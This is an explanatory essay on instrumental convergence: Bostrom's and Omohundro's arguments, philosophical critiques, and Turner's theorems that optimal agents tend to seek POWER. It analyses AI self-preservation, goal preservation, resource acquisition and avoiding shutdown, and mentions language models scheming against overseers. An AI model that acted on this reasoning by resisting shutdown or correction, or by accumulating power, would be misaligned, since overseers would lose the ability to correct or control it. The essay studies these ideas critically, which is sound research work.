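# Predictable instrumental behavior without definite terminal goals

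## What it means for behavior to be predictable when goals are not

In the literature, an agent is anything that chooses actions to achieve some end, such as a person, a firm, or a computer program. An agent pursues a terminal goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with another goal. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, illustrates the distinction with a trip to buy chocolate. A person wants chocolate from the supermarket and needs to drive there, so they pocket their car keys. Then they hear on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate at the supermarket, and they take the keys back out. The person still wants chocolate, and gets a chocolate pizza delivered instead, but no longer wants the keys because they wanted them only as a way to get chocolate.

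A neighbor may not know whether someone wants chocolate, a haircut or a swim. But a neighbor who knows that the person is about to drive somewhere can be fairly sure the person will want their car keys. An instrumental goal can be easier to predict than the terminal goal behind it, because many different ends require the same means. Instrumental convergence is the more general thesis that a wide range of terminal goals give reason to pursue the same instrumental goals, such as staying operational, keeping options open or gaining resources.

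In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) described three ways to predict the behavior of a machine far more intelligent than its makers. If its designers succeeded in giving it a particular goal, one can predict that it will pursue that goal. If it is a digital copy of a human mind, it may have inherited human motives. The third way uses the thesis and works "even without detailed knowledge of an agent's final goals" (his term for terminal goals). An observer looks for objectives that almost any goal would give the agent reason to adopt. Bostrom expected this method to work better for more intelligent agents, because they are more likely to recognize which means really serve their ends.

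He claimed only that the method might predict some aspects of behavior. A much stronger claim is that powerful optimization makes a capable system's behavior precisely predictable even when nobody knows its terminal goals, or when it has no definite or stable ones. That claim could be false even if instrumental convergence is true. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, accepts a version of the instrumental convergence thesis but points to limits on how much we can predict from it.

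Both behavior and goals can be called "crisp." Behavior is crisp when an observer can predict it with probability near one from the agent's situation. A goal is crisp when it is definite enough to determine which of two outcomes the agent prefers. Both come in degrees. An observer might be 99 percent sure of an agent's next move, or 70 percent sure, and the figure depends on how finely the observer describes the move. For example, an observer may be nearly certain that the neighbor will take the car but only 50 percent sure of the route. A goal may determine the agent's preference in almost every comparison, or only when one outcome is much better than the other.

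Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* describes a related spectrum. At the "clean" end, one part of a system's cognition holds the goal, and a separate part uses beliefs and planning to work out how to reach it. At the "messy" end, local habits, impulses and desires are tangled together, and it is hard to tell ends, means and beliefs apart. Carlsmith suspects that people are somewhere in the middle. They can plan for a task they have never seen before, but they can also reach into the cookie jar without having decided to. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that some goals are not explicitly stated, and observers can only infer them from what the agent does.

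An agent can have a definite goal and still not behave predictably. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives the example of a traveler who firmly intends to go to Alaska and could fly or go by sea. The traveler can refuse to fly without any obvious incoherence, because flying is sufficient for getting there but not necessary. An observer who knows the traveler's goal perfectly therefore still can't tell which route the traveler will take. Observers can confidently predict that an agent will use a particular means only if the agent can't easily replace it. Many such means are preconditions or safeguards more than direct causes, such as registering for a conference or getting vaccinated against an illness that would interrupt the school year.

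### Utility, reward and policy

Much of the formal work on this question uses tools from decision theory and reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from numerical feedback on its actions.

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given that action. In standard decision theory, an agent should choose the action with the highest expected utility. The utilities represent terminal goals. Instrumental goals enter only through the probabilities, which describe what the agent believes its actions will lead to. In Yudkowsky's example, someone who came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia would stop wanting to give it to a sick sister but would want her to live as much as before.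 So anyone who predicts an agent's behavior from its situation is also assuming something about its beliefs, usually that they are roughly right.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* works through the decision whether to carry an umbrella on a long walk when the chance of rain is 0.6. One walker gives utility 10 to staying dry with free hands, 5 to staying dry with an umbrella to carry, and 0 to getting wet. Taking the umbrella has expected utility 5, whatever the weather. Leaving it at home has 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4, so this walker takes it. Another walker gives the same three outcomes utilities of 8, 4 and 2. Taking the umbrella is now worth 4 and leaving it 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4, so this walker leaves it at home. Both rank the outcomes in the same order. They act differently because the gaps between the outcomes differ in relative size.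 (Only relative size matters: doubling every utility, or adding 3 to each, would change no choice.)

In the same example, the difference between the two walkers does not always affect what they do. Both take the umbrella when the chance of rain is above two thirds, and both leave it when the chance is below one half. An observer who cannot tell which walker is which can confidently predict that a walker will take the umbrella at 80 percent but has to guess at 60 percent, even though the observer knows the same amount about the walkers' goals in both cases.

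The umbrella example involves a single decision. To model long sequences of decisions, researchers use a Markov decision process (MDP), in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions. An MDP has fixed transition probabilities and a reward for each state (in some versions, for each action in a state). The probabilities depend only on the current state and the chosen action, so the state has to include everything about the past that still matters. Sutton and Barto, in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, describe a battery-powered robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. Its battery is either high or low. When the battery is low, the robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or return to its base to recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1, and recharging earns 0. If the battery runs flat, someone has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3.

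The reward function is the rule that assigns these numbers, and it serves as the agent's goal. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly with some randomness, such as "search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low". A policy is optimal if no other policy earns more reward. The value of a state is the reward the agent can expect to collect from that point on. It can be high even where the reward is zero, as it is for the robot on its way back from the charger. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) use this difference between reward and value to distinguish terminal goals from instrumental ones: the reward function expresses terminal goals, and a state with little reward but high value is an instrumental goal. Confusing the two changes the agent's behavior. For example, Sutton and Barto advise rewarding a chess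 program only for winning, because a program rewarded for capturing pieces might keep capturing them even when that loses the game.

Rewards usually count for less the later they arrive. The discount rate, written γ and set between 0 and 1, fixes how much less: each extra step of delay multiplies the worth of a reward by γ. A delay of nine steps leaves a reward with about 39 percent of its worth if γ is 0.9, and with about 0.2 percent if γ is 0.5. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts. (Economists commonly use the term the other way round, so that a high discount rate means impatience. In an MDP a high γ means farsightedness.)

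Whether the robot recharges can depend on γ alone. Suppose waiting brings in an average of one can per step, searching on a full battery brings in three, and searching on a low battery is too risky to consider. On a low battery with two steps left, waiting twice is worth 1 + γ, while recharging and then searching is worth 3γ. Recharging is better only if γ is above one half. Two robots that get the same reward for each can would therefore act differently if one had a γ above one half and the other a γ below it, because only the first would recharge.

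### Unknown, indeterminate and changeable goals

A goal may seem unclear because the observer doesn't know it or because the goal itself is indefinite. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables better, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. Either way, Alice has a definite goal that the assistant doesn't know. More evidence can help identify an unknown goal like this. For example, the assistant could see what Alice picks when offered ice cream that is as healthy as the vegetables. Until then, it can assign probabilities to her possible goals.

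If an agent's goal is indeterminate, some comparisons between outcomes are unsettled even for the agent, so there may be no hidden answer to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of comparing two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. Someone might judge neither outcome better without judging them equally good. Some economists would call this difficulty an illusion, because they treat preference as only a disposition to choose, and a person who must choose will choose something. Most philosophers take preference to be a judgment that explains choices, so on their view a forced choice between these outcomes need not reveal any preference.

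A changeable goal varies with time, context or wording, but it can be definite at each moment. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) observes that people eat without restraint when they are hungry and remember that they want to lose weight when they are less hungry. An older example, popular with decision theorists, is Ulysses and the sirens. Before he reaches the sirens' island, Ulysses most wants to hear them sing while unrestrained and then sail home to Ithaca. He would rather get home tied to the mast, with some humiliation, than stay on the island forever. But he knows that he will want to stay once he hears the sirens, so he orders the crew to tie him up.

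A result about unknown goals does not automatically apply to indeterminate or changeable ones. Suppose an agent might have any of 100 utility functions, and staying switched on is the best action under 95 of them. An observer who thinks all 100 equally likely, and who trusts the agent to choose well, can be 95 percent confident that it will stay on. Now suppose instead that the agent's goal is indeterminate, and all 100 utility functions together describe it. Five of them favor something other than staying on, so the agent's goal does not rule out doing something else. The 95 is now only the number of ways of filling in the agent's preferences that favor staying on, and no longer measures a probability.

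When goals can change, the inference can be completely wrong. Ulysses would stay untied if he wanted Ithaca throughout the voyage, so that he could sail home, or if he wanted the island throughout, so that he could go ashore. Someone who knew only that he had one of these two goals, and assumed he would keep it, would predict with complete confidence that he stays untied. But he has himself tied to the mast because he expects his goal to change from Ithaca to the island.

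The distinctions matter for AI because a neural network may contain nothing that corresponds to a single goal. Carlsmith argues that the usual reasoning about convergent instrumental goals requires a system to have goals in a strong sense, such that we can describe it as working out strategies to get what it wants. He thinks confusion about this, especially relying too much on the picture of an expected-utility maximizer, is one of the main ways that thinking about AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend) could be substantially misguided. If behavior can be predictable from the situation alone, as carrying an umbrella is when the chance of rain is 80 percent, a theory of idealized agents could still apply to systems without tidy goals. Otherwise, researchers would have to find out what goals a system has, and how definite and stable they are, before they could use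 the theory to predict much about what it will do.

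## The informal argument that most goals share the same means

Before Bostrom named the instrumental convergence thesis, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that advanced AI systems of almost any design would pursue some of the same things. He called these tendencies "drives" and expected systems to have them unless someone explicitly counteracted them. He assumed only that a system has a goal, takes the actions most likely to achieve it, and is powerful enough to change its own software and hardware.

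*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) applies the argument to a chess-playing robot. A better algorithm would help the robot in every later game, so it has a strong reason to improve itself. But a modification that accidentally changed its goals would also affect every later game. The robot therefore has reason to study its own design before it changes anything, and to state its goals clearly enough that later versions keep serving them.

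Omohundro then argued that such a system would make its preferences consistent. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It could drive in circles forever, using up time and energy without ending up anywhere it likes better. Competitors can exploit flaws like this, and Omohundro expected a self-improving system to fix the ones it could without much effort before any competitor found them. In the limit it would behave like an expected-utility maximizer. If he is right, a capable system that starts out with vague or conflicting goals will tend to make them definite. Bostrom was more cautious about a parallel argument for consistent beliefs. A clever bookmaker can take money from someone whose probabilities don't add up, but someone who never bets or never meets such a bookmaker loses little by leaving them inconsistent.

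Once the robot has a clear utility function, it has reason to protect that function, because with a different one it might not play chess. Omohundro noted a few exceptions, such as an agent that chooses to value revenge in order to deter attackers. The argument for self-protection is that a robot can't play chess once someone switches it off, so a robot that wants to play good chess should try to stay on. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reported that his nine-year-old nephew could explain this argument to friends.

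Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more space, time, matter and energy. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) also gives a rule for dividing these resources among an agent's parts. The agent should keep shifting resources to the part where an extra unit would add the most expected utility, until an extra unit would add the same amount in every part. An observer who knows only that an agent follows this rule can't predict how much each part will get, because that depends on the agent's utility function.

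### Bostrom's five instrumental goals

Bostrom inferred that if something makes success more likely across a wide range of goals and situations, many intelligent agents will probably pursue it. He thought the word "drive" was misleading because it suggests an urge that the agent might have to resist. People don't have a drive to file tax returns, but most file them to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other goals.

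Bostrom's list has five items: self-preservation, goal preservation, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. An agent with a goal for the future can usually do more to achieve it if the agent still exists, so it has reason to survive. It is also more likely to keep working toward the goal if the goal stays the same, so it has reason to protect the goal from change. Bostrom thought that, for software agents, keeping the goal could matter more than keeping any particular body. An agent that can copy itself may lose little when one copy disappears, as long as another keeps pursuing the same goal.

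Better reasoning helps with most goals, and so does technology that gets more output from the same inputs. But both take resources, and an agent with reliable expert advisers may not need to know much itself. An agent's need for intelligence can also fall over time. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt larva, which swims around until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

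Even an agent with a modest goal could have a use for unlimited resources. Bostrom considered an agent that only wants to make 32 paperclips. Once it had made them, it could use extra resources to check repeatedly that there really are 32. Each check helps less than the one before, but an expected-utility maximizer would keep checking as long as no alternative had higher expected utility. The example works only if acquiring the extra resources has no relevant downside for the agent. Acquiring them might be too difficult for an agent without the technology to do it easily, and a latecomer might find that others had already claimed them all.

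Bostrom did not expect observers to predict the specific actions a superintelligence would take toward these goals, because it might think of methods that no human would.

### Recognizing a strategy without knowing the goal

Yudkowsky's version, in Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, begins with a visitor to a distant planet who finds a huge structure of metal pipes and superconducting cables. The visitor can guess that intelligent beings built it for some purpose, without knowing what the purpose is, because moving materials and energy efficiently would help in making cars, computers or almost anything else. The best way to get energy to a diamond factory is probably also the best way to get it to a paperclip factory, even though diamonds and paperclips have almost nothing in common.

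Recognizing the work of an intelligent builder is easier than predicting what one will build. Suppose one intelligent species in ten lays superconducting cables, and natural processes almost never produce them. A visitor who finds such cables on a planet can be nearly sure an intelligent species made them, but a visitor who knows only that an intelligent species lives there should put the chance of finding cables at 10 percent.

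To make predictions, Yudkowsky divides all possible strategies into two groups, such as those that involve gathering resources and those that don't. He imagines a large set of goals, represented by short computer programs that assign utilities to outcomes. In Arbital's definition, a group of strategies is convergent if it seems to contain the best strategy an agent could find for at least 90 percent of these goals. The threshold is arbitrary, and Yudkowsky judges by intuition whether a group meets it, without calculating the percentage.

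The groups of strategies have to be broad. People can't predict exactly where a strong chess program will move unless they play as well as it does, but they can be confident that it will beat them. Similarly, people may be able to guess whether a superintelligence would rather gather more resources or never gather any again, without knowing how it would gather them. A narrow strategy such as mining with pickaxes is much less likely to be the best one. An agent will also abandon a usually good strategy when something else works better. For example, a chess program often protects its pawns, but it will sacrifice one if that makes checkmate more likely.

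A strategy also has to be better than the alternatives, not just better than doing nothing. Arbital gives the example of paying someone $20,000 for a plane ticket to San Francisco. This would get the traveler there, but a $400 ticket from someone else would too, and it would leave more money for other goals.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Instrumental Convergence*, on the book's companion website, they compare AI systems to drivers, who have different destinations but almost all need to refuel sometimes. They think this allows "relatively easy calls" about what a superintelligence would do. They expect it to try to survive, gather resources, improve its technology and prevent competition from other superintelligences. They also expect it to prefer fast plans, other things being equal, because slow ones leave more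 time for something to go wrong. The website's *Resources for Chapter 3* explains that an AI "wants" something in their sense if it behaves as though it wants it, whether or not it has anything like human desires.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the likely outcome is very bad for humanity, and that this hardly depends on the details of the AI's goals. Arbital's entry treats convergence as a fact about most possible goals and leaves open what developers will build, so it does not support this forecast by itself. The forecast also depends on premises about what the AI will want, which Yudkowsky and Soares add in If Anyone Builds It. They expect the AI to care about a great many strange things, none of which it could best achieve by leaving people happy and free. They also expect some of its preferences to be open-ended, so that more resources would always help.

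### From useful to pursued

A billion dollars would be useful to most people, but most people don't try to become billionaires. Gallow uses this example in *Instrumental Divergence* to separate two claims in Bostrom's thesis. The first is that a superintelligent agent would probably find things like power, technology and resources useful. The second is that it would probably be rational for the agent to pursue them. Gallow thinks people often confuse the two when they say an AI "will be incentivised" to get something, which could mean either.

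The claim about usefulness is easy to establish if one ignores tradeoffs. Gallow points out that birthday candles and the ability to dance the Macarena are also useful if the agent gives up nothing to get them. Only the claim about pursuit concerns what the agent will do, and it depends on tradeoffs, risks and alternatives. For example, an agent that only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to stockpile resources or improve its own mind first, because that would delay the milk. Bostrom discussed tradeoffs when he went through his list, but left them out of the thesis itself.

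Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, divides the argument into three claims:

- **Goal Realization:** some things would make agents more likely to achieve their goals, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue some of those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

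Thorstad says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, and he hopes his employer will keep paying him. But he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. So someone could know that money is useful to him, and even that he seeks it, without knowing how far he would go to get it.

Some people argue for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit by saying that AI systems will probably be misaligned, meaning they will have goals people don't want them to have. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned, but this is no reason to expect a catastrophe. The argument requires much worse misalignment, such as a system that cares far too little about whether humans are disempowered, or one that values another goal so highly that it would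 accept any harm to people to achieve it.

He doubts that developers will build systems like this, partly because language models already understand a good deal about morality. When he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumors to cure cancer faster, it answered no, giving moral reasons. This is good evidence that GPT-4o understands the objection, but much weaker evidence of what a model would do if it had real power and a strong reason to use it.

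### What it takes to promote a goal

Philosophers commonly hold that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if doing it would promote one of the agent's goals. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that Bostrom therefore needs an account of what "promote" means. Without one, nobody can properly check whether acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal, even though it may seem obvious that it does.

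If promoting a goal means making success more likely, we need a baseline for comparison, and two candidates fail. One is doing nothing. Suppose Artie has applied for a job and will get it only if he does nothing, so even a polite email would lose it. Doing nothing clearly promotes his goal, but it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does. The other baseline is what Artie would do if he didn't take the action. Suppose he can get the job by writing to either the department chair or the dean, and will write to the dean if he doesn't write to the chair. Writing to the chair promotes his goal, but it doesn't make success more likely, because writing to the dean would also have guaranteed it.

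Sharadin thinks the best solution is to say that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with a particular alternative. This greatly weakens the argument for convergence. Suppose a man named Brett is more likely to get almost anything he wants by eating people than by eating poison. This is no reason to fear him unless he is expected to have to choose between the two. Similarly, acquiring extreme resources is better than acquiring none for almost any goal, but an AI may rarely face that choice. The more worrying claim is that acquiring extreme resources is better than acquiring moderate ones, but this is false for many goals. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner store right now is as likely to succeed with $1 as with $1 million.

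The other account Sharadin considers is based on fit, meaning that an action promotes a goal if it makes the world more like the goal describes. If the goal is to count every grain of sand on a beach, counting one more grain promotes it. But gaining resources does not by itself bring the world closer to a complete count. A defender of the argument could reply that the resources would make a complete count more likely, but this reply relies on the probabilistic account and so has the same problem with alternatives.

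Sharadin's demand for a comparison is less of a problem for Yudkowsky's version, which already depends on whether the agent has a better strategy available, as in the plane ticket example. The remaining dispute is over how many goals extreme resources would serve better than moderate ones. Bostrom's example of the 32 paperclips suggests that even an agent with a modest goal could use more resources, but only when getting them has no relevant drawback, and for the person who wants gum now, the delay would be one.

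Open-ended goals, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible, are a harder case for Sharadin. He replies that nobody has shown that most goals are open-ended. He also argues that even if having extreme resources would help with such a goal, trying to get them might not, because the attempt is more difficult and can fail in worse ways.

### Costs, capability and hostile conditions

Extreme resources can be useful to an agent without being worth trying to get, because a failed attempt could leave it worse off. Suppose an agent has a 50 percent chance of achieving its goal with the resources it already has, and would have a 90 percent chance with extreme resources. If it tries to get them and fails, its chance falls to 10 percent, perhaps because people then try to stop it. If the attempt succeeds with probability p, the agent's overall chance of achieving its goal is 0.9p + 0.1(1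 − p), or 0.1 + 0.8p. This is higher than 50 percent only if p is above one half, so the agent should try only if it is more likely than not to succeed.

Defenders of the argument reply that the costs of acquiring resources will be much lower for a superintelligence than for people. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the costs will be low is assuming something about the agent's desires. The argument was supposed to work without such assumptions.

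His answer is convincing for drawbacks like the delay in bringing the milk, which matter only to an agent that cares about them. It is less convincing for the risk of failure. A more capable agent may well be better at getting resources, whatever it wants them for, which would raise p. But it may also be better at achieving its goal with what it already has. If its chance of success without extra resources rises from 50 to 80 percent and the other figures stay the same, the attempt is worthwhile only if p is above 87.5 percent.

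The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne offer a partial defense. They accept that an AI might want power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity, just as a state can seek power and still care somewhat about people in other states. But they think the argument is stronger if it also assumes that people constantly destroy AI systems and replace them with better ones, take the products of their labor, and frustrate most of their goals. Under those conditions, a desire for power or self-preservation is more likely to lead to catastrophe.

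Cappelen and colleagues break this down into three probabilities: that an AI will seek power and self-preservation at some point, that people will treat it very badly, and that a catastrophe will follow if both happen. If these were 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, for example, their product would be just under 5 percent. Instrumental convergence is one of several reasons they give to doubt that alignment will succeed, so it is enough for them if it "shaves a few percentage points" off the probability of success. They also cite experiments in which language models schemed against their overseers, which are a different kind of evidence from the informal argument.

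The informal argument can show what agents have an incentive to do, but not how likely they are to do it. Many agents have some reason to acquire resources because resources are useful, but other reasons may outweigh it. Calculating a probability requires specifying how likely each possible goal is and what options the agent has. Gallow does this by drawing an agent's desires at random and giving the agent a particular decision. He counts an option as convergent, in a weak sense, if the agent is more likely to choose it than if the agent picked at random. With ten options, any probability above 10 percent would be enough.

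## Theorems about optimal agents in Markov decision processes

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) used Markov decision processes to study which actions are optimal for most reward functions. They kept the states and the ways of moving between them fixed, and varied the reward function. Each reward function is definite and unchanging, so their results apply to agents with unknown goals, but not directly to agents with indeterminate or changeable ones.

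Their main example has eight states. From the starting state, the agent can move to a dead end, a left room or a right room. It can never leave the dead end, which can represent shutdown. Each room has an entrance, a lower state and an upper state, and the agent can't leave a room once it enters. In the right room, the agent can stay in the lower or the upper state forever, or move between them. In the left room, it can stay in the lower state, but from the upper state it has to return to the lower one on the next step.

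### Visit distributions and POWER

A policy affects an agent's total reward only through how often and how soon it brings the agent to each state. Turner and colleagues record this in a visit distribution, which adds up the agent's visits to each state, counting a visit t steps from now as γ^t of a visit. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent is in the lower state of the left room. If it stays there forever, it makes 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 discounted visits to that state. If it alternates between the lower and upper states, it makes about 5.3 discounted visits to the lower one and 4.7 to the upper one. To find a policy's value, one multiplies the discounted visits to each state by the reward there and adds the results.

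If a policy picks one fixed action for each state, an agent in the lower left state has two possible visit distributions, one from staying and one from alternating. An agent in the lower right state has three, because it can also move to the upper state and stay there. An agent in the dead end has one. These numbers depend only on the environment, so one can compare the agent's options in different states before specifying any rewards.

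Turner and colleagues define the POWER of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

R(s) is the reward for being in s, and V*(s, γ) is the value of s to an agent that follows the best policy for that reward function. The average is over reward functions drawn from a chosen distribution. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it can no longer affect. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts the remainder into an amount per step, so that POWER doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

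For example, suppose each state's reward is drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. An agent in the dead end gets the same reward at every step, and that reward averages 1/2, so the dead end has POWER 1/2. An agent in the lower right state can get the better of two rewards at every later step. The larger of two uniform draws averages 2/3, so that state has POWER 2/3. The lower left state is in between, at (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 when γ is 0.9. An agent there also has two rewards to choose from, but it can collect the upper state's reward at most every other step.

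Moves that can be undone in one step make little difference to a patient agent's POWER. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent can get from either of two states to the other in one step, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ. When γ is 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. Large gains and losses come from actions that are hard to undo, such as entering the dead end.

POWER also depends on the chosen distribution of reward functions. If every reward function in the distribution rewards only the dead end, the dead end has the most POWER. Tarsney's related conclusion in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* is that an agent's options can't always be ranked by power without substantive information about its final goals.

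### A vote among rearranged reward functions

Turner and colleagues avoid relying on a single distribution by comparing each reward function with rearranged versions of itself. In the example, a reward function is a list of eight numbers, one for each state. Its orbit is the set of all reward functions made by rearranging those numbers among the states, which has 8! = 40,320 members if all the numbers are different.

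They then compare two actions, such as going left and going right, within each orbit. They count the reward functions for which going right is optimal and going left isn't, and those for which the opposite is true, ignoring the rest. "Most" reward functions favor right, in their sense, if the first count is at least as large as the second in every orbit. Each reward function counted has equal weight.

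The same method works for distributions over reward functions, which also have orbits. If every state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, rearranging the states leaves the distribution over reward functions unchanged, so its orbit has only one member. Counting orbit members then reduces to comparing how likely each action is to be optimal under that distribution.

Going right never loses to going left in the example, because the right room contains a copy of the left room. One permutation swaps the two entrances, the two lower states and the two upper states, and leaves the start and the dead end fixed. It turns every route through the left room into a possible route through the right room. For any reward function u, let u′ be u with the rewards swapped in this way. Let Left(u) and Right(u) be the most reward an agent can get under u by going left and by going right,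 respectively.

Suppose u favors left, so Left(u) > Right(u). The best left route under u has a mirror image on the right that earns just as much under u′, so Right(u′) ≥ Left(u). Likewise, the best left route under u′ has a mirror image on the right that earns just as much under u, so Right(u) ≥ Left(u′). Putting these together gives

Right(u′) ≥ Left(u) > Right(u) ≥ Left(u′).

So u′ favors right. Repeating the swap turns u′ back into u, so each reward function that favors left has its own partner that favors right. The dead end doesn't affect this pairing, because its reward is the same under u and u′.

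Some reward functions also make going right optimal without having a counterpart that makes going left optimal. Suppose both upper states have reward 1 and all other states have reward 0. An agent can collect 1 at every step in the right room but only at every other step in the left room, so going right is optimal. Swapping the rooms leaves this reward function unchanged, so it has no such counterpart.

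Proposition 6.9 generalizes the argument to any action whose visit distributions contain a copy of those available after another action. It has two parts, and both hold at every discount rate:

- If an agent that takes the action with fewer options can't return to its current state, then for most distributions the other action leads to at least as much POWER on average.
- If the agent can reach the states beyond the two actions only by taking one of those actions now, then for most distributions the action with more options is at least as likely to be optimal.

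Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. Breaking the vase immediately would strictly reduce the robot's options, so they suggest that optimal policies tend not to do it.

### Shutdown

Few environments contain the exact copies that Proposition 6.9 requires. Theorem 6.13 is easier to apply because it concerns agents that maximize their average reward per step over an unlimited future. Their average depends only on the share of time they spend in each state in the long run, so rewards collected before they settle into this long-run pattern don't matter. The paper calls these shares a recurrent state distribution. In the example, the agent could spend all its time in the dead end, all of it in the lower left state, or half of it in each of the two right-hand states, among other possibilities.

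The theorem compares two sets of these long-run outcomes. Suppose one set contains a copy of the other, and the remaining outcomes that could be uniquely best share no states with either set. Then, for most distributions, an optimal agent is at least as likely to end up in the larger set as in the smaller one. Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single state where the agent could stay forever. If the agent could also stay forever somewhere else, then for most distributions it is at least as likely to end up outside the given state as in it.

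This does not always mean the agent will avoid the state. A robot might drive through the middle of a room without stopping there for good. But an agent can't pass through a shutdown state on its way to another state, so if it would do better to end up elsewhere, it has to avoid shutdown.

Turner and colleagues apply the corollary to Pac-Man, keeping the rules of the game but allowing any reward function in place of the usual score. In one position, the player dies immediately by going left but can reach thousands of long-run outcomes by going another way. Most reward functions therefore favor not going left, though few of them resemble the actual score. The result is about avoiding immediate death. Some of the long-run outcomes are later deaths, which can lead to many different states because the model's "game over" state shows the final position on the board.

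Turner and colleagues concluded that an agent of this kind would generally stop people from deactivating it, if it physically could. They also conjectured that patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They did not prove this, and wrote that they did not yet understand formally when POWER-seeking would disempower others. POWER is only an agent's ability to achieve a range of goals, so, as Thorstad points out, an agent could seek it to benefit humanity or save the whales.

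### How sharp the prediction is

Since a tie is enough for "most", the theorems so far guarantee only that the action with more options does at least as well as the other. A simpler environment lets us calculate an actual probability. Suppose going left leads to one terminal state, and going right lets the agent choose among k terminal states. Each terminal state's reward is an independent draw from the same continuous distribution, and the agent is so patient that only its final state matters. Each of the k + 1 terminal states is equally likely to have the highest reward, and k of them are on the right, so the agent goes right with probability k/(k + 1).

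This is 50 percent when k is 1, 75 percent when k is 3, and 99 percent when k is 99. Counting rearrangements of the rewards gives the same answer, because if all the rewards are different, the left state has the highest of the k + 1 terminal rewards in exactly one out of every k + 1 rearrangements.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) proves a more general result. If the larger set of long-run outcomes contains n suitable copies of the smaller set, then in every orbit at least n times as many reward functions favor the larger set as favor the smaller one. In the eight-state example, the agent can stay forever in any of three states besides the dead end, so avoiding the dead end is optimal for at least three quarters of the reward functions in every orbit. Turner suggests that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it optimal for Pac-Man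 to die immediately.

The result covers only whole copies. If the left has two terminal states and the right has three, the right contains one whole copy of the left, so the theorem guarantees only a tie. With independent rewards, the agent would go right 60 percent of the time. Turner conjectured that the vote also reflects fractional advantages like this one, but did not prove it.

A comparison between two options can also be misleading when there are more than two. With independent uniform rewards, a patient agent in the eight-state example goes right about 47 percent of the time, left 29 percent, and to the dead end 24 percent. An observer can be 76 percent confident that the agent will avoid the dead end. But a prediction that it will go right would be wrong more often than not, even though right is better than left for most reward functions.

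The agent's patience also matters. At γ = 0, it considers only the next state's reward, so with independent rewards it is as likely to go left as right, however large k is. Theorem 6.13 covers the limit as γ approaches 1. Turner and colleagues left extending the theorem to agents whose γ is merely close to 1 for future work.

The figure of k/(k + 1) is for an observer who has no idea which terminal state has the highest reward. Someone who knows that the terminal state on the left has the highest reward can be certain that a patient agent will go left, even if there are a million terminal states on the right.

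### When seeking POWER is a detour

With uniform rewards, the POWER of a state from which the agent can choose among k terminal states is also k/(k + 1), because the average of the largest of k uniform draws equals the chance that one more draw would be smaller than that largest one. Even so, optimal agents do not always tend toward states with more POWER, as a counterexample by Turner and colleagues shows.

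In the counterexample, the agent can go north to a state with POWER 3/4 or northeast to a state with POWER 2/3. Rewards are again uniform and independent, and the agent is patient. Every long-run outcome that could be uniquely best from the northeastern state is also available from the northern one, which offers at least one more. Yet going northeast is optimal with probability 2/3, compared with 1/3 for going north, even though the northern state has more POWER.

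POWER and the probability of being optimal can disagree because POWER depends on how much reward the agent could get, whereas the probability depends only on how often one action is better than another, not on how much better it is. They agree when the two actions lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes and one set contains a copy of the other. Turner and colleagues think such choices are reasonably common where actions are irreversible.

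### What the theorems assume

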